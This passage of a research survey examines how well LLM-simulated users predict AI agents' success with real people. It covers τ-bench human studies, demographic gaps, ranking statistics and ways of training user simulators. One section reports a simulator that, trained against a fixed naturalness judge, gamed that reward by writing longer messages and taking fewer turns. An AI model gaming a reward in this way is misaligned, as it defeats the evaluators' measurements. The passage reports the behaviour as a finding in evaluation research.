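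The weights within each part are just as arbitrary. Style is the average of eight features and reactions to errors is the average of three, so accusatory language counts for almost three times as much as politeness. How often a customer uses a long dash counts as much as politeness. Average message length is counted under both style and information. The part for reactions to errors also counts emotional or accusatory words anywhere in the conversation, even if the agent hasn't made a mistake.

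The separate measurements are still useful. Zhou and colleagues themselves warn that the index doesn't replace its parts and recommend reporting behaviour, task outcomes and ratings separately.

### Putting systems in the right order

A developer choosing between agents needs the simulated users to rank them as people would. Researchers often measure this with *Kendall's τ* (unrelated to τ-bench). With no ties, it is

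$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. A swap between the best and the worst system counts the same as a swap between two that are almost equal.

To calculate τ, a researcher needs the correct ranking of the systems, and finding it usually takes an experiment with people. In *An exploration of tester-based evaluation of user simulators for comparing interactive retrieval systems* (2021), Labhishetty and Zhai proposed avoiding that experiment by validating a simulated user on systems whose ranking is already known, as Balog and Zhai explain. A developer could do something similar by removing an agent's tool for looking up customers' orders. If simulated customers succeed just as often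 without the tool, they are no use for comparing agents. The weakness of this check is that the ranking is most certain when the difference between systems is largest, and almost any simulated user can detect a large difference.

Labhishetty and Zhai's later method, RATE, estimates the reliability of the simulated users and of the sets of systems together, so neither has to be trusted in advance. These estimates can be wrong if most of the simulated users share a fault, because their mistakes will then confirm one another.

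Most evidence about rankings comes from search engines. *SimEval-IR* (2026) tested how well simulated users could rank ten search systems on four collections of searches. Their rankings were compared with one based on human judgements of which documents were relevant. Three of the simulated users took account of whether a result was relevant, and all three scored at least 0.77 for agreement on every collection, which means they misordered no more than about 5 of the 45 pairs of systems. A fourth considered only a result's position on the page, and its ranking was no better than chance on three of the four collections.

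Simulated users that behaved more like real users also tended to rank systems more accurately, but the relationship was loose. Across 48 cases, ranking agreement had a correlation of −0.43 with the divergence between simulated and real users in how far down the page they clicked, where a larger divergence means less realistic behaviour. This measure of realism therefore accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in ranking agreement. On one of the collections, the correlation was much stronger, at −0.75.

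A program can rank systems fairly well without behaving much like a user. *AutoSim* (2026) simulates people who search by conversation and gives each one a persona. In a test on ten systems without personas, its ranking had a τ of 0.56 with the official ranking from NIST, the US standards institute, though the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.85. *AutoSim* attributes this agreement to the language model's skill at judging whether a result is relevant. The persona makes the program behave more like a user but doesn't produce the agreement with NIST.

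That skill may be less useful for ranking customer-service agents, whose success depends on what the customer tells them and when. The User-Sim Index can't show whether this is true, because ranking requires at least two agents and Zhou and colleagues had people talk to only one.

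## What comparisons with real people have found

Zhou and colleagues used τ-bench to test an agent that ran on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers.

The participants lived in the United States and signed up through Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Each read a customer's instructions beside a chat window, played that customer, and typed a stop command when the matter seemed settled. Three separately recruited groups each covered all the tasks, which gave 495 conversations. Zhou and colleagues then ran the tasks with 31 language models as the customer. Other researchers had trained four of these models to simulate users or to behave more like people.

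With 495 conversations, the human result has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 14 points. But 77.8% is the highest result from any of the 31 models, and the typical gap is smaller. The agent succeeded less often with the four specially trained models than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble with complicated instructions, not to realism.

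### How the simulated customers behaved

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, postcode and order number, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, given the same task, wrote a full sentence with the name and postcode and added that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns, and the participant took eight.

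The general-purpose models were more polite and wordier than people, gave more details at the start, and expressed doubt differently. GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of its turns, twice as often as people did. UserLM-8b, one of the specially trained models, hedged in only 3.0% of its turns and used words of certainty such as "definitely" in 10.6%, compared with 1.0% for people.

When something went wrong, simulated customers tended to look for a way round it. GPT-4o, playing the customer, proposed a different approach in 19.1% of its turns, compared with 8.4% for people. In one airline scenario, the agent opened the wrong booking. The human participant repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised for not knowing the right booking number and told the agent to add three bags to the booking it had found. Zhou and colleagues chose this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often a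 polite customer leads an agent to make a mistake.

Zhou and colleagues tried to reduce these differences by describing them in the simulated customer's prompt. They instructed GPT-5-mini, which played the customer in 50 tasks, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors.

| Share of the customer's turns that | People | Usual prompt | New prompt |
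|---|---|---|---|
| contain a polite expression | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| express uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| contain a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| express emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| propose a different approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |

Politeness moved towards the human level, but the measures in the other four rows moved away from it. The calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29, so the agent's results with simulated users also moved further from its results with people. This was a small trial of one prompt, and a different prompt might work better, but it shows that a developer can't assume a more human-sounding prompt gives a more accurate score.

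### What the customers thought of the service

The participants filled in a survey after each conversation, and their opinion of whether the agent had succeeded had little to do with the automatic score. They judged 70.6% of the runs that scored 0 to be successful, and 33% of the runs that scored 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

Some of this disagreement is about what success means. If the shop's policy forbids a refund, an agent that politely refuses one can score 1 even though the customer leaves without her money. Of the conversations that participants marked as a properly explained refusal, 81% scored 1. Cases where the customer was satisfied but the agent scored 0 are harder to interpret. The score may be wrong, because some of τ-bench's answer keys contain errors, or the customer may not have noticed a mistake, such as a refund sent to the wrong card. Zhou and colleagues'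 survey supports their conclusion that the automatic score misses much of what people value in a service, but it doesn't show that customers were better judges of what had happened in the database.

A simulated customer's satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute for a real customer's. When GPT-5.1 filled in the survey, it scored the agent slightly lower than the participants did on completing the task, but much higher on the experience. It rated the agent's resemblance to a human representative 1.11 points higher on a scale with only three steps, and its answers also indicated more willingness to use the agent again.

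### Differences between groups of people

The results so far don't distinguish between groups of people. *Lost in Simulation* describes a second τ-bench experiment that compared groups within the United States and in three other countries. The agent ran on GPT-4o.

To test how much the choice of simulated customer matters, the researchers first ran all 115 retail tasks three times with each of four models as the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing only the customer moved the score by almost nine points. The researchers couldn't tell whether Sonnet 4.5 raised the score because it was a more capable customer or because it had seen the tasks during training.

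The researchers then had about 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play customers in 18 of the retail tasks, with each person doing four. They removed names and personality descriptions from the instructions so that participants would write as they normally do. The agent's success rate with simulated customers on these 18 tasks was 50.0%.

| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error, in percentage points |
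|---|---|---|
| US, white, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, Black, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated score is almost exactly right for the first group and more than ten points too high for the second. The gap between the two American groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was 8 points among people aged 18 to 34 and 19 points among those over 54, although the older Black group had only 22 members. The differences between countries could be due to chance.

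The experiment doesn't show that dialect caused the gap. The researchers kept only white participants who reported speaking mostly Standard American English and Black participants who reported speaking mostly African American Vernacular English, so the effect of dialect can't be separated from that of other differences between the groups. The usual measures of style don't explain the gap either, since both groups wrote about 12.5 words per turn and used polite expressions in 19% to 20% of their turns. But the agent chose the right action and filled in the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with Black participants, compared with 25.2% with white participants. A simulated customer could match real people's message length and politeness without revealing this problem.

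Telling the model where its simulated customer came from had mixed results. When the researchers added an Indian name and the city of Mumbai to the prompt, the calibration error for Indian participants fell by 7.9 points. The equivalent prompt for Kenya raised the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points. *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* also reports that reliability differed between groups. Models imitated patients most reliably in groups whose members gave similar answers and least reliably in groups whose answers varied, the groups a hospital would most want to test.

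### Does simulation understate success on hard tasks?

*Lost in Simulation* also concluded that simulated customers understate the agent's success on the hardest tasks, and its abstract repeated this claim when the paper appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026. The researchers had measured difficulty by running each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. On the three tasks with no successes in those runs, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of its conversations with American participants.

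Five runs are too few to distinguish an impossible task from a difficult one. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, the chance that it fails all five runs is 0.8⁵, or about a third. The tasks with no successes will therefore include some on which the agent was unlucky, and its success rate on those will rise in the next set of runs, whether a person or a simulator plays the customer. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

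Running the simulated customers again on the 18 chosen tasks would have removed the problem. The January 2026 version of the paper describes no such rerun. The simulated scores appear to come from the same five runs used to sort the tasks, because the overall simulated score of 50.0% is exactly the average of the six levels (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%).

The paper doesn't estimate how large the rebound should be, so the following calculation is not the researchers' own. Suppose that every true success rate from 0 to 100% is equally common among the tasks. After $x$ successes in five runs, the expected success rate in a new run is then

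$$\frac{x+1}{7}$$

which is 14% for a task with no successes, 57% for one with three and 86% for one with five. Even if the simulated customers behaved exactly like people, sorting the tasks this way would create an average calibration error of about 8.6 points. The researchers found 15.1 points for the American participants as a whole.

Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They reran the 18 tasks after telling the simulated customer to be less polite, and 11 moved to a different difficulty level. They took this as a sign that difficulty depends on the wording of the prompt. But under the assumption above, about 11 would have moved by chance even with the same prompt.

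Close to half of the apparent understatement on the hardest tasks could therefore come from the sorting. The remaining difference, between 14% and 30.8%, may be real, but it rests on three tasks and its size depends on the assumed true success rates. The finding for moderately hard tasks is more secure, though it also rests on only three tasks. On tasks with three successes in five runs, the agent succeeded in 39.0% of conversations with people, far below the 57% expected from a rerun.

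Zhou and colleagues largely avoided the problem, because a few unlucky runs have little effect on an average over 31 simulated customers.

### Tutors and writing assistants

Each τ-bench experiment used only one agent, so the experiments can't test rankings. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) compared nine chat assistants in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 paid participants used an assistant to work through a maths problem or write a document. The participants chose their own problem or topic and then rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

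GPT-4o then played the user with the same assistants, and another copy of GPT-4o rated them. Dou and colleagues divided the conversations into 27 groups, each covering one assistant and either one of three maths difficulty levels or one of three document types. They used a rank correlation with the same scale as Kendall's τ to measure how similarly people and the simulation ranked these groups.

With an ordinary prompt, the correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the prompt included a profile of the participant whose conversation GPT-4o was imitating. A profile could cover the person's message length, feedback style, existing knowledge and the kind of document they wanted. The simulated student wrote about 90 words per message with an ordinary prompt and 23.5 with the best profile, compared with 15.5 for people.

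In tutoring, the best profile described only how the student interacted, such as whether the student asked for clarification. Imitating a person's grammar and punctuation made little difference by itself. This agrees with evidence from τ-bench that some visible differences between people and models hardly affect the result.

The improvement may be smaller for a new assistant, because GPT-4o wrote each profile after reading the conversation it was supposed to reproduce. For example, if a poor tutor irritated a student, who replied with short complaints, the profile would describe a terse and critical student. The simulated student would then be harsh with the same tutor partly because the profile already reflected the real student's judgment of that tutor. Dou and colleagues later used one fixed set of profiles to rank 18 assistants, which prevents this, but the 18 included models such as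 GPT-5 that none of the participants had talked to.

The documents were also a fairly easy test because people gave seven of the nine assistants similar ratings, and only the two small Phi-3 models stood out. Some of the agreement may come from recognising these two, while a developer usually has to choose between assistants that are all reasonably good.

A tutoring conversation cost $0.09 with a simulated student given a profile and $5.33 with a real person. The saving is large enough that even an imperfect simulated user can be worth using, provided that someone has measured its errors.

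Dou and colleagues also showed how much results vary between people. In 34 cases, two participants worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant. In 35% of these pairs, one participant reached the right answer and the other didn't.

### Members of the public asking for medical advice

In customer service, the agent makes the final change to the database, but in other uses a person has to act on what the assistant wrote, so a test also has to predict whether people understand and follow it. Bean, Payne and colleagues studied this with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026).

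Bean and colleagues randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, which could use whatever it normally would at home, such as a search engine. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. They had to choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

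When the models received the whole scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

In the transcripts, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, much less often than when tested alone. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete account of the symptoms, and that the person added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Participants also did not report many of the correct suggestions they received. The chatbots named an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, and only about a third were correct, so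 people without medical training had to guess which to believe.

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model in place of each participant. The simulated patients got better and less varied results than people did. Across the scenarios and chatbots, success with simulated patients was only weakly related to success with people. Chatbots' scores on multiple-choice questions from medical exams predicted success with people no better. In several cases, a chatbot scored above 80% on questions about the relevant conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered correctly.

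The three chatbots are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms. But the real and simulated patients used the same chatbots, so the chatbots' age doesn't explain why the two groups' results differed. To predict how well real people do with a chatbot, a simulated patient would have to leave out the symptoms that people leave out and doubt the advice that they doubt. A language model that knows enough medicine to recognise the condition is poorly suited to doing either.

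### How far to trust people who play a part

All four human comparisons used people acting out a task or doing one for pay, and none of the τ-bench participants had lost any money or missed a flight. This could distort the results in either direction. Participants with nothing at stake may accept a wrong refund that a real customer would dispute, and those paid by the task may write terse messages such as "Daiki Johnson 80273" to finish quickly.

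Participants also have to remember instructions that a real customer wouldn't need. A person who wants a red suitcase doesn't forget its colour halfway through the conversation, but someone playing her might. *Lost in Simulation* examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers to decide who was responsible. It blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers. The paper describes the human errors as the kind that real users make. Some must be, but others may be lapses in playing the part, which would make an agent look worse than it would with real customers.

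Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by using a language model to screen the conversations, keeping only those in which the participant had followed the instructions and answered the survey carefully. The remaining participants were unusually reliable role-players, so carelessness is less likely to explain their lower success rate. But screening may also have removed some of the confusion that real customers would show. The chat window also showed participants some of the agent's intermediate steps, which the simulated customers couldn't see.

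The comparisons therefore show that simulated customers differ from people who have read the same instructions, but not how either group compares with the people who contact a real shop. A model might be closer to real customers than the participants were, but nobody has shown that it is, and a developer would need that evidence to defend relying on the model.

The findings may also depend on the narrow choice of agents and tasks. People talked only to GPT-5.2 in one τ-bench experiment and only to GPT-4o in the other. Zhou and colleagues repeated the simulated part with an agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro and five of the simulated customers. Those customers ranked much the same in their resemblance to people, but no people took part, so the size of the gap between simulated customers and people is unknown for that agent. The 18 tasks in the other experiment are enough to compare large groups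 of participants but too few to learn much about any one level of difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues tested 31 models as simulated customers. Within OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models behaved more like real people, but in the other families they did not reliably do so.

### Correcting a simulated score with a small human sample

Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test agents on many tasks with simulated customers and on a smaller set with people, including easy and hard tasks from every domain. Developers can also combine the two sets of results into one estimate. Suppose an agent succeeds on 78% of 1,000 tasks with simulated customers. The developer picks another 100 tasks at random from the same source and runs each one twice, once with a simulated customer and once with a person. The agent succeeds on 77% of these with simulated customers and 64% with people.

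On the 100 shared tasks, the simulation overstated success by 13 percentage points. The developer can subtract the same amount from the large simulated result:

$$\hat V=\bar S_N+(\bar H_n-\bar S_n)=0.78+(0.64-0.77)=0.65$$

Here $\bar S_N$ is the success rate on the $N=1{,}000$ tasks that only simulated customers attempted, and $\bar S_n$ and $\bar H_n$ are the rates with simulated customers and with people on the $n=100$ tasks that both attempted. If the shared tasks are a fair sample, this estimate is right on average, no matter how unrealistic the simulated customers are.

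It is not always precise. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, follows from

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{\sigma_S^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_H^2+\sigma_S^2-2\rho\,\sigma_H\sigma_S}{n}$$

where $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_H$ measure how much the results vary from task to task with simulated customers and with people, about 0.42 and 0.48 in this example. The correlation $\rho$ measures how well the two kinds of customer agree about which tasks the agent passes. It is high if the agent mostly fails the same tasks with both.

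If the correlation $\rho$ is 0.7, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.038, compared with 0.048 using the 100 people alone. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the standard error is 0.055, so adding the 1,000 simulated runs makes the estimate worse. The two methods have equal standard errors when $\rho$ is about 0.48. The uncorrected estimate of 0.78 has a standard error of only 0.013, even though it is 13 percentage points too high for people.

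The developer can avoid making the estimate worse by giving the simulation less weight:

$$\hat V_\lambda=\bar H_n+\lambda\,(\bar S_N-\bar S_n)$$

With $\lambda=1$ this is the previous formula, and with $\lambda=0$ it uses only the results from real people. The best weight is about 0.31 when $\rho$ is 0.3 and about 0.73 when $\rho$ is 0.7. The standard errors are then 0.046 and 0.036, which the developer could get without simulation by testing 109 and 180 people, respectively. These figures are slightly optimistic because she has to estimate the weight from the same 100 tasks.

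Neither τ-bench experiment reports this correlation, but the weak relationship that Bean and colleagues found between simulated and real patients suggests it can be low. An easy way to raise it is to average many runs of each shared task with simulated customers. A single run may fail by chance, so the average better reflects how hard the task is in simulation.

The correction applies only to people like those whose data produced it. If the 100 participants were mostly speakers of Standard American English, the corrected score could still be much too high for other customers, so each group that matters needs its own human sample. If the developer picks extra hard tasks for people to attempt, she also has to weight the results by how common such tasks are.

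A correction measured on one agent may be wrong for another. In the hypothetical example of two agents and missing order numbers, agent A scored 0.86 in simulation and 0.66 in use, a difference of 0.20. Subtracting 0.20 from agent B's simulation score of 0.79 gives 0.59, but B scored 0.74 in use. The developer would keep A and reject the better agent, so she needs to test both with people.

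## Models trained to imitate users

The more closely a simulated user behaves like real people, the less researchers have to correct afterwards. Most of the simulated customers in the τ-bench comparisons were general-purpose chat assistants that had only been prompted to act like customers. Researchers have tried to make simulated users more realistic by giving the model descriptions of real people or by training it on messages that real people wrote.

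### Why a helpful assistant makes a poor user

Chat assistants learn to go along with what the other person wants, while a user has to insist on what she wants and end the conversation once she has it. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested whether a prompt alone can make an assistant act like a user. They prompted the model to spread its request over several short messages and make an occasional typing mistake.

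In one test, GPT-4o played a user who asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o tried to answer its own question 61% of the time. In another, the assistant couldn't answer and offered to help with something else, and GPT-4o dropped its original question in 29% of cases. It almost never ended a conversation where the real user had. An AI-text detector rated GPT-4o's opening messages 3% human on average, compared with 90% for real users' messages.

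GPT-4o-mini stayed in the user's role in 80% of the multiple-choice conversations, about twice as often as GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o is the more capable assistant.

### Personas drawn from real conversations

The easiest remedy is to add a persona to the prompt, as τ²-bench did with its office administrator and retired librarian. However, RealUserSim, a project published in May 2026, found that models exaggerate the behaviour a hand-written instruction describes, some more than others, according to *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026). The RealUserSim researchers call this *directive amplification*. A simulated customer whose prompt says "impatient" might complain in every message, when a real one would have sent a single curt reply. The agent's score then partly depends on how strongly the model playing the customer reacts to the word "impatient".

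RealUserSim instead extracts its personas from real conversations in WildChat. Each persona is a structured set of instructions based on what one person did. The developer can then base the mix of personas on data from real conversations rather than on her guesses about customers. But a general-purpose assistant still has to play each persona, and it may exaggerate even an accurate description.

### Training on the user's side of the conversation

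Naous and colleagues changed the model instead of the prompt. They trained UserLM-8b to write the user's side of a conversation, in four steps.

1. The researchers removed near-duplicates from WildChat, which left 384,336 English conversations. They divided these by user, so that nobody's messages appeared in both the training and the test data.
2. GPT-4o summarised what each user wanted, leaving out the details. Without a summary, the trained model would be hard to steer towards a particular task. With a complete one, it would only have to repeat what it had read.
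3. They cut each conversation into examples. A conversation with three user messages gives four examples. The model has to write the first message from the summary alone, and the second and third from the summary and the conversation so far. After the assistant's last reply, it has to write a marker that ends the conversation.
4. They trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on about a million of these examples. They started from the base model, which can continue a text but hasn't yet learned to be an assistant. Starting from the assistant version gave worse results.

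To measure how well a model predicts what users write, they used *perplexity*:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th word or part of a word in the real users' messages, and $P$ is the probability the model assigned to it after reading everything before it. A perplexity of 7 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely options. UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4 on conversations from a separate collection, compared with 36.3 for the assistant version of the same Llama model.

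UserLM-8b also did better on the earlier tests. It stayed in the user's role in 94% of the multiple-choice conversations and kept to its original question in 95% of the other conversations. Its opening messages were as varied as real users' messages, and the detector gave them an average score of 80% for being human.

Naous and colleagues then had UserLM-8b bring 65 maths and programming tasks to an assistant based on GPT-4o, ten times each. The assistant's average score was 57.4%, compared with 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user. The researchers consider the lower figure more realistic, but the experiment didn't include human users, so it can't show which figure is closer to how the assistant would score with real people. UserLM-8b also made up demands much more often than GPT-4o did, such as forbidding two of Python's built-in functions, and these may have caused some of the assistant's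 failures.

τ-bench does have human results, and there the specialised models did badly. The four that Zhou and colleagues tested, including UserLM-8b, scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the User-Sim Index, compared with 76.0 for the best general-purpose model. Zhou and colleagues' explanation, trouble with complicated instructions, fits the way UserLM-8b learned. Its training summaries left out the details, so it had no practice in carrying out instructions as detailed as Sophia Silva's. If it forgets to say that she pays only with certificates, the agent may charge a card and fail the task.

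### Training against a judge

A model trained to predict the next recorded message can also fall back on the most common phrases. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, saw this when they built simulated users for Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on real sessions. As the number of training sessions grew from 40,000 to 160,000, the share of three-word phrases that were distinct within a simulated session fell from 0.907 to 0.867, compared with 0.965 for real users.

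To restore the variety, they trained a judge, as Meshi and colleagues did to measure resemblance, but used its estimates as a reward. After each message from the user, the judge estimates the probability $p_t$ that the session is real. The reward for message $t$ is the change in the logarithm of the odds:

$$r_t=\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}-\log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}$$

A message that lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.20 has a reward of −1.39. Raising the probability from 0.50 to 0.55 gives a reward of 0.20, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 gives 0.75, because it is harder to improve a session that already looks real.

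For the two messages with the lowest rewards, the simulated user writes eight alternatives, and the alternative with the highest reward becomes the preferred version. The researchers keep a pair only if the preferred message has a positive reward and the original a negative one. They then train the simulated user with *direct preference optimisation*, which makes the preferred messages more likely and the originals less likely. They train a new judge on sessions from the improved simulated user and repeat the process.

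Each version needs a new judge because a judge learns only the clues that give away the version it was trained on. If the first version often says "I guess so", the judge learns to look for that phrase, and the next version stops using it. Further training against the old judge would then reward any new strange habit that didn't resemble the old one.

Members of the research team saw a real and a simulated session side by side and tried to pick the real one. They were right 67% of the time before the first round and 55% of the time after three rounds. Guessing would give 50%. The comparison used only 100 pairs for each version.

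Zhu and colleagues also tested whether results with the simulated users predict how chatbots perform with real users. They compared how often each of 14 versions of the chatbot made mistakes in simulated and real sessions, using GPT-5 to identify the mistakes.

| Simulated user | Correlation with the real rates of mistakes |
|---|---|
| Llama, prompted | 0.63 |
| Llama, trained on 160,000 sessions | 0.53 |
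| The same after one round with a judge | 0.69 |
| After two rounds | 0.82 |
| After three rounds | 0.78 |

Training on real sessions alone gave a slightly lower correlation than using a prompt, though it brought the overall rate of mistakes closer to the real one. The judge seems to have raised the correlation, but with only 14 chatbots, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.83 without the judge and from 0.51 to 0.94 after two rounds. The study has an advantage over both τ-bench experiments because its real users brought their own problems to the chatbot instead of playing a part. But most of the researchers work for the company that makes the chatbot, and nobody has repeated the test on an agent that uses tools.

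### Sounding human and staying on task

A judge of this kind rewards only resemblance. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, added rewards for following instructions. Their UserLM-2.0 first learned from recorded conversations, as UserLM-8b did, and then from reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r=r_{\text{quality}}\,(r_{\text{coverage}}+r_{\text{naturalness}}+r_{\text{termination}})$$

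The quality term is 0 if the simulated user copies its instructions, repeats an earlier message word for word or starts writing the assistant's part, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the task's details that the user has conveyed, according to a language model. Naturalness is 1 if the judge thinks the conversation is more likely real than simulated, and 0 if not. Termination is +0.2 if the user ends the conversation after conveying everything, −0.2 if it ends the conversation too early and 0 if it doesn't end it.

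A simulated user that conveys four of five details, passes the judge and then leaves gets 0.8 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.6. If it had conveyed all five, it would get 2.2. If it starts acting as the assistant, it gets nothing, regardless of how it does on the rest. Gul and colleagues give it only a general description of its task, to discourage it from reciting the task, and score coverage against the detailed list.

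They retrain the judge every 25 steps, using conversations from recent and earlier versions of the simulated user. When they kept the judge fixed, the simulated user reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns. Other detectors did not accept these conversations as natural.

The next table compares the finished model with versions trained on different rewards. A conversation counts as natural if at least one of three detectors scores it as more likely human than not. It is valid if it also meets the quality rule, ends properly and conveys at least 80% of the details.

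| Simulated user | Details conveyed | Passes as natural | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Trained with a fixed judge | 88.7% | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Trained without a naturalness reward | 90.4% | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Trained without coverage and termination rewards | 89.8% | 81.2% | 19.0% |
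| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

A fixed judge gave worse results than no judge. Replacing it with a prompted language model hardly helped, and the two versions had pass rates of 14.0% and 24.5%. Without the coverage and termination rewards, the simulated user sounded more human than the finished model but ended only 30% of its conversations, so few were valid.

Reinforcement learning mainly improved how well UserLM-2.0 stays on task. Its pass rate for naturalness rose by less than four percentage points, even though passing requires satisfying only one of three detectors. The strictest detector, which Gul and colleagues trained separately for each simulated user, gave UserLM-2.0 an average score of 9.4% for being human, down from 25.3% before reinforcement learning. Real users scored 96.4%.

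UserLM-2.0 still does poorly on detailed tasks. When a task had seven details, about as many as Sophia Silva's, only 13% of its conversations were valid, compared with 82% of real ones. It was also trained only on conversations with chatbots that didn't use tools, and Gul and colleagues didn't test whether it predicts an agent's success with people.

### Turning a session into a persona

*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) is mainly about that test. It presents calibrated user embeddings (CUE), a method for choosing the input to the model that plays the user without changing the model itself.

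An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents something, here how a person behaved in one session. To prepare the training data, a language model compares what a real user wrote with what four simulated users would have written at the same points, and with other people's sessions. It then writes short instructions about the differences. Some concern behaviour that people generally share and simulated users lack, while others concern this person's own behaviour or writing style.

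CUE uses these examples to train two parts. An *encoder* reads a session and turns it into an embedding. Its training encourages it to give nearly the same embedding when the names and other details of the task change, so that the embedding represents the user rather than the task. A *decoder*, a small language model, turns the embedding into written instructions. CUE adds eight messages from similar sessions as examples and places everything in the usual prompt for the simulated customer. Any language model can then play the customer. A third part can generate new embeddings for users who resemble the people in the training data but aren't copies of any of them.

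Kantharuban and Mueller tested this on 483 of the human conversations that Zhou and colleagues had collected. The agent, based on GPT-5.2, had succeeded in 61% of them. For each conversation, CUE encoded the participant's behaviour as a persona, and a simulated customer with that persona attempted the same task with the same agent. The researchers also tested RealUserSim and Persona Policies, which automatically searches for ways of writing personas that make simulated users more realistic. Persona Policies received only the task, not the participant's conversation.

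The third column below measures how well a judge could tell simulated conversations from real ones. Lower is better, and a score of 0.44 means the judge nearly always could. The last column is the difference between the agent's success rates with simulated customers and with people.

| Model playing the customer | Method | Distance from people, according to the judge | Error in success rate, in percentage points |
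|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Plain prompt | 0.44 | 9 |
| | Persona Policies | 0.09 | 22 |
| | RealUserSim | 0.24 | 11 |
| | CUE | 0.18 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | Plain prompt | 0.38 | 21 |
| | Persona Policies | 0.17 | 34 |
| | RealUserSim | 0.32 | 32 |
| | CUE | 0.14 | 12 |

With both models, Persona Policies and RealUserSim made the simulated customer more convincing but the agent's score less accurate. With a small Llama model, the plain prompt was off by 21 points, and every other method, including CUE and UserLM-8b, was off by at least 32. The one clear exception was RealUserSim with GPT-5.4 Mini and profiles that didn't come from the participants. Its error was 5 points, the lowest in the comparison.

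This is probably because the personas interfere with the task. A customer who has to be vague and impatient may never give the order number, and then the conversation fails whatever the agent does. A language model read the failed conversations and decided whether the agent, the customer or the software was to blame. With Gemini, the customer's share of the blame differed from the human figure by 67 percentage points for Persona Policies and 62 for RealUserSim, compared with 12 for the plain prompt and 6 for CUE.

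CUE was the best of the persona methods in most of these tests, but it clearly beat the plain prompt on the success rate only with Gemini. It was also not very good at predicting which conversations would fail. Kantharuban and Mueller measured this with a macro-F1 score, which averages the accuracy on successes and on failures and is 1 for perfect agreement. CUE's best score was 0.62, and the plain prompt's was 0.56. A program that declared 61% of the conversations successful at random would get about 0.50. (Nor would two people playing the same customer always get the same result, so a score of 1 isn't a realistic target.)

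As with Dou and colleagues' profiles, the persona comes from the conversation it is meant to reproduce, so it could contain hints about the outcome. Such hints probably don't explain the accuracy on the overall success rate, because the error with Gemini was still 12 points when using newly generated embeddings, which can't contain them. The experiment used only one agent, so it can't test rankings.

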